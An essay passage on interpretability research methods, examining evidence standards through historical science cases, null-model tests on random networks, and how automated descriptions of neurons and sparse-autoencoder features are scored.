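Olah and Jermyn support the third premise by contrasting interpretability with mature physics. A physicist deciding between two theories of gravity can look for one number for which the theories predict different values. But a physicist in the 1800s who wondered why the sun shines could not have tested the right theory against its rivals, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is closer to the second situation. Researchers still have to work out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number carries too little information to suggest any.

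They call the second premise the *signal of structure*, meaning a pattern in the observations that could not have come from the measurement or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. They compare it to statistical significance. A significance test checks whether noise could explain the result of one planned comparison, whereas the signal of structure is a pattern nobody predicted that is far too elaborate to be noise. Their examples include Hooke's cells and the weights between curve detectors. They add that cherry-picking does not invalidate such a find, because Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out of the book.

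Olah and Jermyn warn that a precisely measured metric may track the wrong thing, though they don't reject measurement itself. They describe papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property of interest, and measure it carefully. The error bars show how precisely the researchers know the metric, but not whether it is related to the property. Their illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same averages, spreads and correlation that look very different when plotted. They also admit that a change to how they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising on summary statistics, and that they realized their mistake only when they inspected the features.

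### N-rays and the canals of Mars

The historical examples in this argument are all successes. People remember Hooke because cells turned out to be real. A fair test of the first two premises also has to include striking observations that led nowhere.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Observers detected it in a dark room by watching for a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen. Dozens of other scientists reported seeing it, and Blondlot published wavelengths for the rays. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, but the experimenters went on reporting the spectrum.

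The belief in canals on Mars lasted longer. Giovanni Schiaparelli drew the planet with a network of fine lines in 1877, and from the 1890s Percival Lowell drew hundreds of long, straight lines that met at junctions. Other astronomers saw lines too. Lowell thought the network was too regular to be natural and concluded that Martians had built it. In 1903 Edward Maunder and Joseph Evans asked schoolboys to copy pictures of Mars that had no canals on them. Some of the boys, who sat where they could only just make out the smaller details, drew canals. Spacecraft photographs from 1965 onwards showed that Mars has no canals.

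Lowell's network had plenty of structure, but much of it came from human eyesight, which tends to join faint spots into lines. Olah and Jermyn could fairly answer that their definition excludes this case because the pattern had another source, but the astronomers who drew the canals didn't believe it had one. The definition gives the right conclusion once a researcher has ruled out every other source, which takes most of the effort.

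Olah and Jermyn also argue that cells are too complex to be an artefact of the microscope. But microscopes have produced structured artefacts. In 1823 Henri Milne-Edwards reported that animal tissues consist of tiny globules of about the same size. Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister looked again in 1827 with a better lens and could not find them. Historians usually attribute at least some of the globules to poor optics.

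Even the successes fit the first premise only loosely. Olah and Jermyn say that the discovery of spectral lines, the bright lines of particular colours that a hot gas emits, only really became quantitative when Niels Bohr linked them to the orbits of electrons in 1913. But Anders Ångström had measured the lines of hydrogen precisely by 1868, and in 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for their wavelengths in nanometres:

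λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3 this gives 656.21, the value Ångström had measured for the red line. Nobody knew why the formula worked, but it gave Bohr something exact to explain. In this case precise measurement came well before understanding and helped produce it.

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single neurons, and on methods that highlight the important parts of an input, has relied too much on intuition and on examples that look meaningful, which has produced an illusion of progress. They want researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Olah and Jermyn might reply that nobody yet knows which hypotheses are worth testing. Both positions are reasonable if they apply to different stages of research, since a researcher can use intuition to guess that a neuron detects curves, then test it on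 a set of drawings and find that it doesn't.

The weights between curve detectors are better evidence than the canals, because a researcher reads them directly from the network and can't see numbers that aren't there. But the researcher may still pick out by eye which weights to report. If each of the 25 weights in a five-by-five grid were positive or negative at random, the chance of matching a particular pattern of signs would be 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. But a researcher who looks through 50,000 grids, and would find any of 1,000 patterns meaningful, has 50 million chances of a match and should expect one or two by luck.

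One striking grid is therefore weak evidence, contrary to what Olah and Jermyn say about cherry-picking. A family of rotated grids is stronger evidence, because the first arch determines what the grid for the next orientation should look like, and the chance of that grid matching by accident is again 1 in 34 million. These figures are only illustrative, since real weights vary in size as well as sign and people accept imperfect matches. Even so, the rotated copies make it almost certain that the weights have a structure, although they don't show what the structure does.

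### A microprocessor with a known design

Olah and colleagues believe that their evidence for curve detectors meets the standards of neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether methods that meet those standards lead to understanding. They applied popular neuroscience techniques to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its individual transistors to how it runs a program. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

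In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The most interesting of the remaining 385 were those that stopped one game and left the other two running. None of these transistors is dedicated to a particular game, though a brain cell with the same effect might well become known as the Donkey Kong cell. Each belongs to some simple component, such as a circuit that adds two numbers, which one game happens to depend on in a way that the others don't.

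This experiment was quantitative, anyone with the simulator could reproduce it, and it established a causal effect. The obvious interpretation was still wrong, and Jonas and Kording could be sure of that only because they knew how the chip works.

Jonas and Kording also considered an analysis that had grouped some of the chip's transistors by their connections. It revealed real patterns, such as a group of transistors that hold information from one step to the next. But it did not show how the chip computes, and it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip physically has only one. They conclude that the methods they tried revealed interesting structure without meaningfully explaining how the chip processes information.

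These results count most heavily against claims that rest on ablation alone. For example, removing the detector for right-facing dogs had the expected effect, but that would be much weaker evidence for the label if researchers hadn't also examined the weights. The results count less against tracing how simple parts combine into complex ones, since that is how engineers understand the chip. One criterion of understanding that Jonas and Kording discuss is being able to replace a part with a synthetic copy. The hand-coded curve detectors are an attempt to meet it.

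They also concede that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one function of a brain this way, but people who study artificial networks have more freedom to choose inputs that isolate one, as with the drawn curves.

### What methods find in random networks

Maunder and Evans learned something about the canals by showing the boys a picture without any. Researchers can similarly test an interpretability method by applying it to a null model, a system that lacks the structure they hope to find.

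A well-known null model in neuroscience dates from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. They found places where the signal appeared to depend on the emotions in the photographs. A scan consists of thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tested each one separately. If a test gives a false alarm once in 1,000 times, a scan with 10,000 voxels will produce about ten false alarms from noise alone. These false alarms disappear when researchers correct for the number of tests.

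*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, did better than chance. As with the salmon, correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss this way, because a probe can do far better than guessing on a random network.

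The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. If k out of B random networks score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that training made no difference. If 7 random networks out of 100 do as well, p = 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05. With 100 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

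The researchers ran this comparison on three tasks, with 100 random networks for each. When probes had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. When probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model called Pythia-160m. The random networks in this task kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input, and randomized only the later weights. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the gap between them was far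 too large to be chance.

A random network can do so well because it preserves information about its input. Each word still produces its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with words such as "dreadful". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore does not conclude that trained networks lack information about sentiment or grammar. It attributes to training only what a trained network has beyond the random ones. For sentiment, that difference was too small to detect, though it grew in the later layers.

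SAEs face the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Another language model described each feature based on text that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in new examples would activate the feature.

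Descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks in many settings. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model whose input was fresh noise for every token, so a repeated word had a different input each time. Its features scored close to chance. The scores can therefore detect a complete lack of consistent structure, but they often don't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

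The features themselves make the result less mysterious. One feature from an untrained network fires on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, equipment for practising a task, or running shoes. Another, from a network with random weights, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described this one as responding to people or entities with authority over something. Both features fire consistently, but they do little more than recognise a string of letters.

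Heap and colleagues suggest that the regularity may come from language itself. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of possible features, nearly all of them zero, and D combines them into a shorter list of activations. A random layer with weights W then outputs

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. This toy calculation leaves out the nonlinearity. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make such structure more pronounced, but they did not determine which explanation matters more.

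They then looked for a measure that would separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature they calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation that came from each distinct token, and from these shares the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. Features of the random networks generally had lower entropy and did not become more complex in later layers. Only the trained networks had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture a good deal about trained networks that random ones lack, but they object to treating a high average score as proof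 of it.

These experiments show that structure is not reliable evidence of what a network has learned. The "trainers" feature isn't noise, but the network hadn't learned it. Olah and Jermyn raise a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. They note that these maps can look highly structured because they mostly copy the structure of the image. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work which found that some saliency maps still look plausible after a network's weights have been randomised.

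The experiments also support Olah and Jermyn's warning about metrics, though a numerical comparison with random networks revealed the problem. Reading a few descriptions might not have, since descriptions of random features can sound just as sensible.

The curve circuit is in a stronger position, because independent random weights would not produce its family of rotated arches.

Null models do not replace exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, which covers much of what Olah and Jermyn defend. But once someone presents a hypothesis as a finding, comparing it with a null model often takes little compute, and as few as 20 random networks can give a p-value below 0.05. Cajal could not grow a brain with random connections to see what his stain would show. For many methods, researchers who study artificial networks can run the equivalent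 test in an afternoon, so early neuroscience is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Olah and colleagues also suggested that if artificial networks led neuroscientists to discover a previously unknown feature in brains, this would be extremely strong evidence that different networks learn similar features. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, might be such a feature.

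Researchers have since found something similar in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the first cortical area that processes vision while mice looked at 5,100 photographs. They trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response, then used it to generate 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but should all excite the neuron strongly. The next day they showed images like these to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, not far below the 85% the researchers had aimed for.

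For many neurons, the generated images had two parts. One contained a texture that could shift without weakening the response, and the other had to contain a fixed pattern. In about 77% of neurons, the shifting texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues then used their model to predict how 1,200 neurons would respond to images in which an object and its background had different stripes. It predicted that 99% would respond most strongly to an image containing a boundary. For 39%, the preferred boundary separated fine stripes from coarse ones at the same angle, and for another 38%, the stripes differed in both width and angle. Most of the simulated versions of Hubel and Wiesel's cells used for comparison preferred uniform stripes with no boundary.

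The mouse neurons closely resemble the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, but they don't match exactly. Those detectors need fine detail on one side and little on the other, whereas the mouse neurons also need a particular pattern on the coarser side. The evidence for the preferred boundaries comes from the model's predictions, and the recordings from living mice confirm mainly that the two-part images excite the neurons. Ding and colleagues obtained similar images from a model with a different architecture, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from the first model's convolutional architecture rather than from the neurons.

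The two projects were also not fully independent, since Sophia Sanborn co-wrote the mouse study and Olah and colleagues thank her for discussing links between their work and neuroscience. But the method did not specifically look for differences in detail, because its images only had to be varied and excite neurons.

The result makes it more likely that high-low frequency detectors are a natural way to find the edges of objects, and less likely that researchers imposed the category on InceptionV1. It is good evidence for universality in this one case. Olah and colleagues had called their own evidence for universality anecdotal, because they had only seen a couple of simple features recur across image networks. One successful prediction about a simple visual feature does not show how many other features brains and artificial networks share. It also lends little support to labels for neurons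 deeper in the network, such as those for dogs and cars.

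## Scoring the description of a neuron

Researchers spent months on ten curve detectors, but a language model can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. To cover that many, they need a way to produce descriptions in bulk and a score that separates good ones from bad ones.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that almost all scores compare two lists. One list gives the neuron's activation on each input. The other records whether the description fits each input, according to a person, existing labels or another model. The scores differ in how they compare the lists and in which inputs they include, and either choice can make a poor description look perfect.

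Suppose a neuron fires on 100 photographs out of 10,000, all of them poodles. The other photographs include 400 of dogs, none of them poodles, so 500 photographs show dogs in total. "Poodle" is the right description and "dog" is too broad. But both descriptions fit every photograph that activates the neuron, so someone who looks only at the top photographs would score both as perfect. Jaccard overlap divides the number of photographs that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either or both. The result is 100/100 = 1.0 for "poodle" and 100/500 = 0.2 for "dog".

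### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied this overlap to regions of images. They combined several collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They then scored each neuron as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
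3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the area where marked and labelled regions coincide, and divide it by the area that either of them covers.
5. Keep the concept with the highest score, and count the neuron as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

A score of 0.04 is low. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But a much higher cut-off would wrongly exclude neurons that detect common concepts, because the regions a neuron marks cover so little of each image. If sky covered 10% of the total area, a neuron that marked only sky could score only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors they find but not how the networks rank, so the method is more reliable for comparing networks than for judging one neuron.

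The method is also limited to a fixed list of concepts. It gave the label "crosswalk" to a neuron that people had described as responding to horizontal lines. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per neuron with the most activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the list had few words for simple patterns. The raters saw only strongly activating regions, so they could not have detected that the label "dog" was too broad for a neuron that responds only to poodles.

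### Explain, simulate and correlate

A fixed list of concepts is more limiting for language models, whose neurons may respond to anything from a topic to a pattern of punctuation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) therefore had GPT-4 describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL in its own words, and then used GPT-4 to score the descriptions.

GPT-4 first receives the five excerpts, out of 60,000, that activate the neuron most strongly. Each token comes with the neuron's activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 then writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4 receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the activation on each token. It gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4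 gives 8 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, the prediction is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

The third step compares the predictions sᵢ with the real activations aᵢ by calculating their correlation:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score is 0.97.

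OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Predictions with that correlation account for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activation. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but more capable models wrote descriptions that scored higher, so OpenAI expected the method to improve.

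Transluce, a non-profit research lab, improved it the following year. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each neuron gets two descriptions, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. One language model writes 25 candidates from samples of the most activating excerpts. A smaller model, trained for the task, simulates the activations each candidate implies, and the candidate whose simulated activations correlate best with the real ones is chosen. For one neuron in the last layer, two vague candidates about technical terms scored 0.04 and 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The cost was about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

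Choi and colleagues also described a subset of the neurons by hand. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This does not show that the automated descriptions are better, because the simulator was used to pick the best of 25 candidates for each one, whereas the human descriptions were not selected this way. The simulator was also trained on machine-written descriptions. One neuron responds to terms from reinforcement learning according to both its automated and its human description, but the automated one scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74. A change of wording can therefore move the score by more than the average gap between automated and human descriptions.

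### Altering the labels

The poodle neuron suggests a way to test the scores themselves. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* takes a description that fits a neuron well and corrupts its labels. The *missing labels test* deletes half of the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The *extra labels test* adds random false labels until there are twice as many labels, as if the description were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

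For the poodle neuron, the missing labels test leaves 50 photographs with the label "poodle" and the extra labels test leaves 200. If we treat the neuron as simply on or off, six common scores change as follows:

| Score | Correct labels | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating images that fit the description | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
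| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls the first share recall and the second precision because it treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Researchers who treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two names. Accuracy is the share of all images on which the neuron and the description agree. AUC compares a random image that activates the neuron with a random image that does not. It is the probability that the description fits only the first image, plus half the probability that it fits both or neither.

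Looking only at the top images measures the first share, which stays at 1 however many false labels the researchers add. Accuracy and AUC fall only slightly in the extra labels test, because 9,900 of the photographs do not activate the neuron and nearly all of those still have the right label. The less often a neuron fires, the less these two scores fall. If it fired on one image in 10,000, doubling the labels would lower accuracy by 0.0001 and AUC by half as much, while overlap would still drop to 0.5. Many neurons and sparse autoencoder features fire rarely.

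The researchers tested 18 scores on image and language models. They required each score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons. They ran this on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. Five scores passed everything:

- Jaccard overlap
- the F1 score, which combines the two shares and always ranks descriptions in the same order as overlap
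- correlation
- cosine similarity, which is like correlation without subtracting the averages
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve

Recall and AUC failed the extra labels test, so they can favour descriptions that are too broad. Precision failed the missing labels test, as did a popular score that compares the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the description with its average on the rest. Both can favour descriptions that are too narrow. Accuracy failed both tests, and so did rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank. Two other scores gave mixed results.

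A second experiment used neurons with a known correct description, such as the output neuron for each category in an image classifier. The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest, where 1 is perfect. Scoring by correlation reached 0.88, by overlap 0.81 and by recall 0.67. However, output neurons may differ from those in the middle of a network, where descriptions are most needed.

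Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed them, but adding a constant to the neuron's activation changes the score a great deal. A good score also does not guarantee that training produced the pattern, as the earlier experiments with random networks showed.

### Which inputs count

Correlation passed, and both Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used it, but they did not calculate it on a representative sample. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts might contain no activity to predict. The usual solution is to combine random excerpts with excerpts that strongly activate the neuron.

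For the poodle neuron, the correlation between "dog" and the neuron's activity over all 10,000 photographs is 0.44. The correlation is much higher in a sample of 25 photographs that activate the neuron and 25 chosen at random. Only about one of the random photographs will show a dog of another breed, and if exactly one does, the correlation is 0.96. More than a third of such samples will include no dog of another breed, so "dog" will score a perfect 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* confirms the problem on real neurons. With inputs sampled this way, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of the neurons.

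Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and five random ones, which leaves even fewer chances to detect that a description is too broad. In the same example, five random photographs would include no other breed about four times out of five. The example slightly understates their test, because an excerpt contains dozens of tokens, and even in the top excerpts the neuron doesn't activate on many of them. A description that wrongly covers those tokens will lose points, but it may lose none for wrongly covering words that seldom appear near the text that activates the neuron most strongly.

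EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but the excerpts used for scoring are unlikely to reveal this, because the top excerpts contain "stop" only where the feature fires and random excerpts rarely contain the word. Bills and colleagues had already come across this problem. In their contribution notes, they credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

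*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that researchers can keep the extra top inputs if they correct for them afterwards. Suppose they label all 100 photographs that activate the poodle neuron and 100 of the other 9,900. Each photograph in the second group then stands for 99. About four photographs in that group will show dogs, representing 396 in the full collection, so the overlap for "dog" is 100/496, or 0.20. This takes 200 labels instead of 10,000. The estimate is rough, because a sample with two dogs would give 0.34 and one with six would give 0.14, but even 0.34 is far from a perfect score.

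Human labels of this kind are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) planned a study with three raters per input and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per description. The expected error in the correlation was still 20% to 25%, depending on how the ratings were combined. At that price, checking one description for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about a million dollars.

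A fair sample from one collection of text may also miss part of what a neuron responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, using several collections, including Wikipedia, books and questions from Quora. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another collection had a different theme or no apparent theme.

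Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the fact that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly to how BERT arranges sentences in the space of activations, where different collections occupy different regions. The sentences that activate a neuron most therefore tend to come from whichever cluster lies furthest in that neuron's direction. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 5 on recipes, 8 on contracts and 1 on everything else. It would look like a cooking neuron in a collection of recipes and travel writing, but like a legal neuron in a collection of contracts and news. They found the same effect for directions that combine many neurons.

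*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests another cause, that the BERT researchers examined only the top sentences. A score that included weaker activations would help where a collection contains both kinds of text. It would not help with the collection of recipes and travel writing, because "cooking" fits that collection perfectly by any of the 18 scores. This is a failure of reproducibility, and the only remedy is to test the description on other collections.

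### Predicting a neuron's response by eye

Some researchers skip the written description and test whether people who have seen examples can predict what a neuron will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activate a unit in InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs activates it more. People were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualisations and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

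This confirms that feature visualisations are informative, although the photographs included as a baseline were more useful. But 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the two new photographs activates the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. Someone who believes that the poodle neuron detects dogs can go wrong only when the photograph that hardly activates it also shows a dog. If that photograph is chosen at random, this happens in 4% of pairs, and the person will still guess correctly in half of those. They will therefore be right 98% of the time, even though their description has an overlap of only 0.2. The AUC of "dog" is also 98%, since AUC measures the success rate in this kind of choice.

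In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used a similar task to compare nine image models, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability. The comparison between models is more informative than the success rates, because the task was easy but the same for every model. People did worse when the two photographs had less extreme activations, which is further evidence that success with extreme activations does not extend to the rest of a neuron's range.

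### When a neuron fires and what it causes

All these scores test a description only against when the neuron fires. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

As described earlier, GPT-4's best-scored descriptions did poorly on both counts when Huang and colleagues tested them. In the test of when neurons fire, the results were 64% and 50%. A neuron with exactly those results would have an F1 score of 0.56 and an overlap of 0.39, even though descriptions in this group had correlations close to 1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* attributes the gap to the way Bills and colleagues sampled their excerpts.

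The failure to find a causal role doesn't mean that the neurons do nothing. A model may spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one has no visible effect, or the neuron may affect something other than the concept in its description. Either way, a high correlation is not evidence that the model uses the neuron as described.

Selectivity and importance can also come apart in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the selectivity of each unit with the index

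(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on the category that excites it most and r is its average on all other categories. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The researchers then ablated units and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. The units with high selectivity were not reliably the ones that mattered most. A unit that responds neatly to one category may be easy to describe, but the network may lose just as much without a unit that nobody can describe.

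Overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance, however. If a network recognises a thousand equally common categories, and ablating a unit destroys its ability to recognise one of them, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) also measured accuracy on individual categories. Selectivity was again a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but it did help predict which units mattered for particular categories. The two results are compatible because a unit that is highly selective for dogs may matter a good deal for recognising dogs while having very little effect on overall accuracy.

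### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single short description can't cover everything a polysemantic neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires on all 60 photographs of cat faces and all 40 of car fronts in a collection, and on nothing else. "Cat faces" has an overlap of 0.6 and "car fronts" 0.4, but "cat faces or car fronts" scores 1. Two methods from 2026 are meant to find the parts of such combined descriptions automatically, and both use Transluce's descriptions for comparison.

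*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from excerpts that strongly activate a neuron. A language model writes long descriptions of them, splits these into single conditions and groups the conditions with similar meanings. Each group gets a description, which the model revises for up to five rounds. In each round the model proposes eight new versions, and the method keeps the one with the highest correlation under a simulator like the one Transluce used. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Revision raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama.

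These figures compare *NeuronScope* only with a version without the revision step. The neurons were the 200 most frequently active in each layer, so they may not be typical. Correlation passes both label tests if the texts used for scoring are a fair sample, but not if strongly activating texts dominate. Liu and colleagues define each of a neuron's meanings by the strongly activating texts that belong to that meaning.

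*NeuronScope* does compare some of its descriptions with Transluce-style ones in words. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama, the older method produced a description about American cities with universities or similar institutions, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world in any context. These are hardly three separate meanings, since each includes the one before. If the last is accurate, the other two can only explain why some towns activate the neuron more than others. If it isn't, it is too broad, as in the poodle problem, and the scoring texts would need to include plenty of ordinary towns to reveal this.

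*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method called ROTATE that finds a neuron's parts from its weights, without running any text through the model. The method multiplies a weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal state into predictions, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. It then measures the kurtosis of these numbers, which is high when a few of them are far from the rest. If one token out of 100 has the value 10 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is about 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Neurons with a single clear meaning tend to have high kurtosis.

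ROTATE searches for a direction v that has high kurtosis but stays close to w, by minimising

−λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where K is the kurtosis for v, cos(w, v) is 1 when the two directions coincide, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times. A language model describes each direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a channel, using its main tokens and the texts that best match it. Another combines dozens of these into a description of the neuron. Because the search itself uses no text, a narrow collection can't bias which channels it finds, although it can still affect how the model describes them.

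Avrahamy and colleagues compared the combined descriptions with Transluce's on 150 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed a Google language model a text that activates the neuron, together with both descriptions, and asked which one explains the activation better. They ran every comparison with the descriptions in both orders and counted a win only if the answers agreed. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that they cover moderate activations better, an area where Choi and colleagues had said their own descriptions were weak.

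The comparison is not evidence that the descriptions are more accurate overall. The judge sees only texts that activate the neuron, so the comparison doesn't test whether a description is too broad. If the judge saw only photographs of poodles, "poodles, other dogs, cats and furniture" would do as well as "poodles", unless the judge happened to prefer the shorter answer. The comparison therefore has the same flaw as recall, and it may favour a description assembled from dozens of parts.

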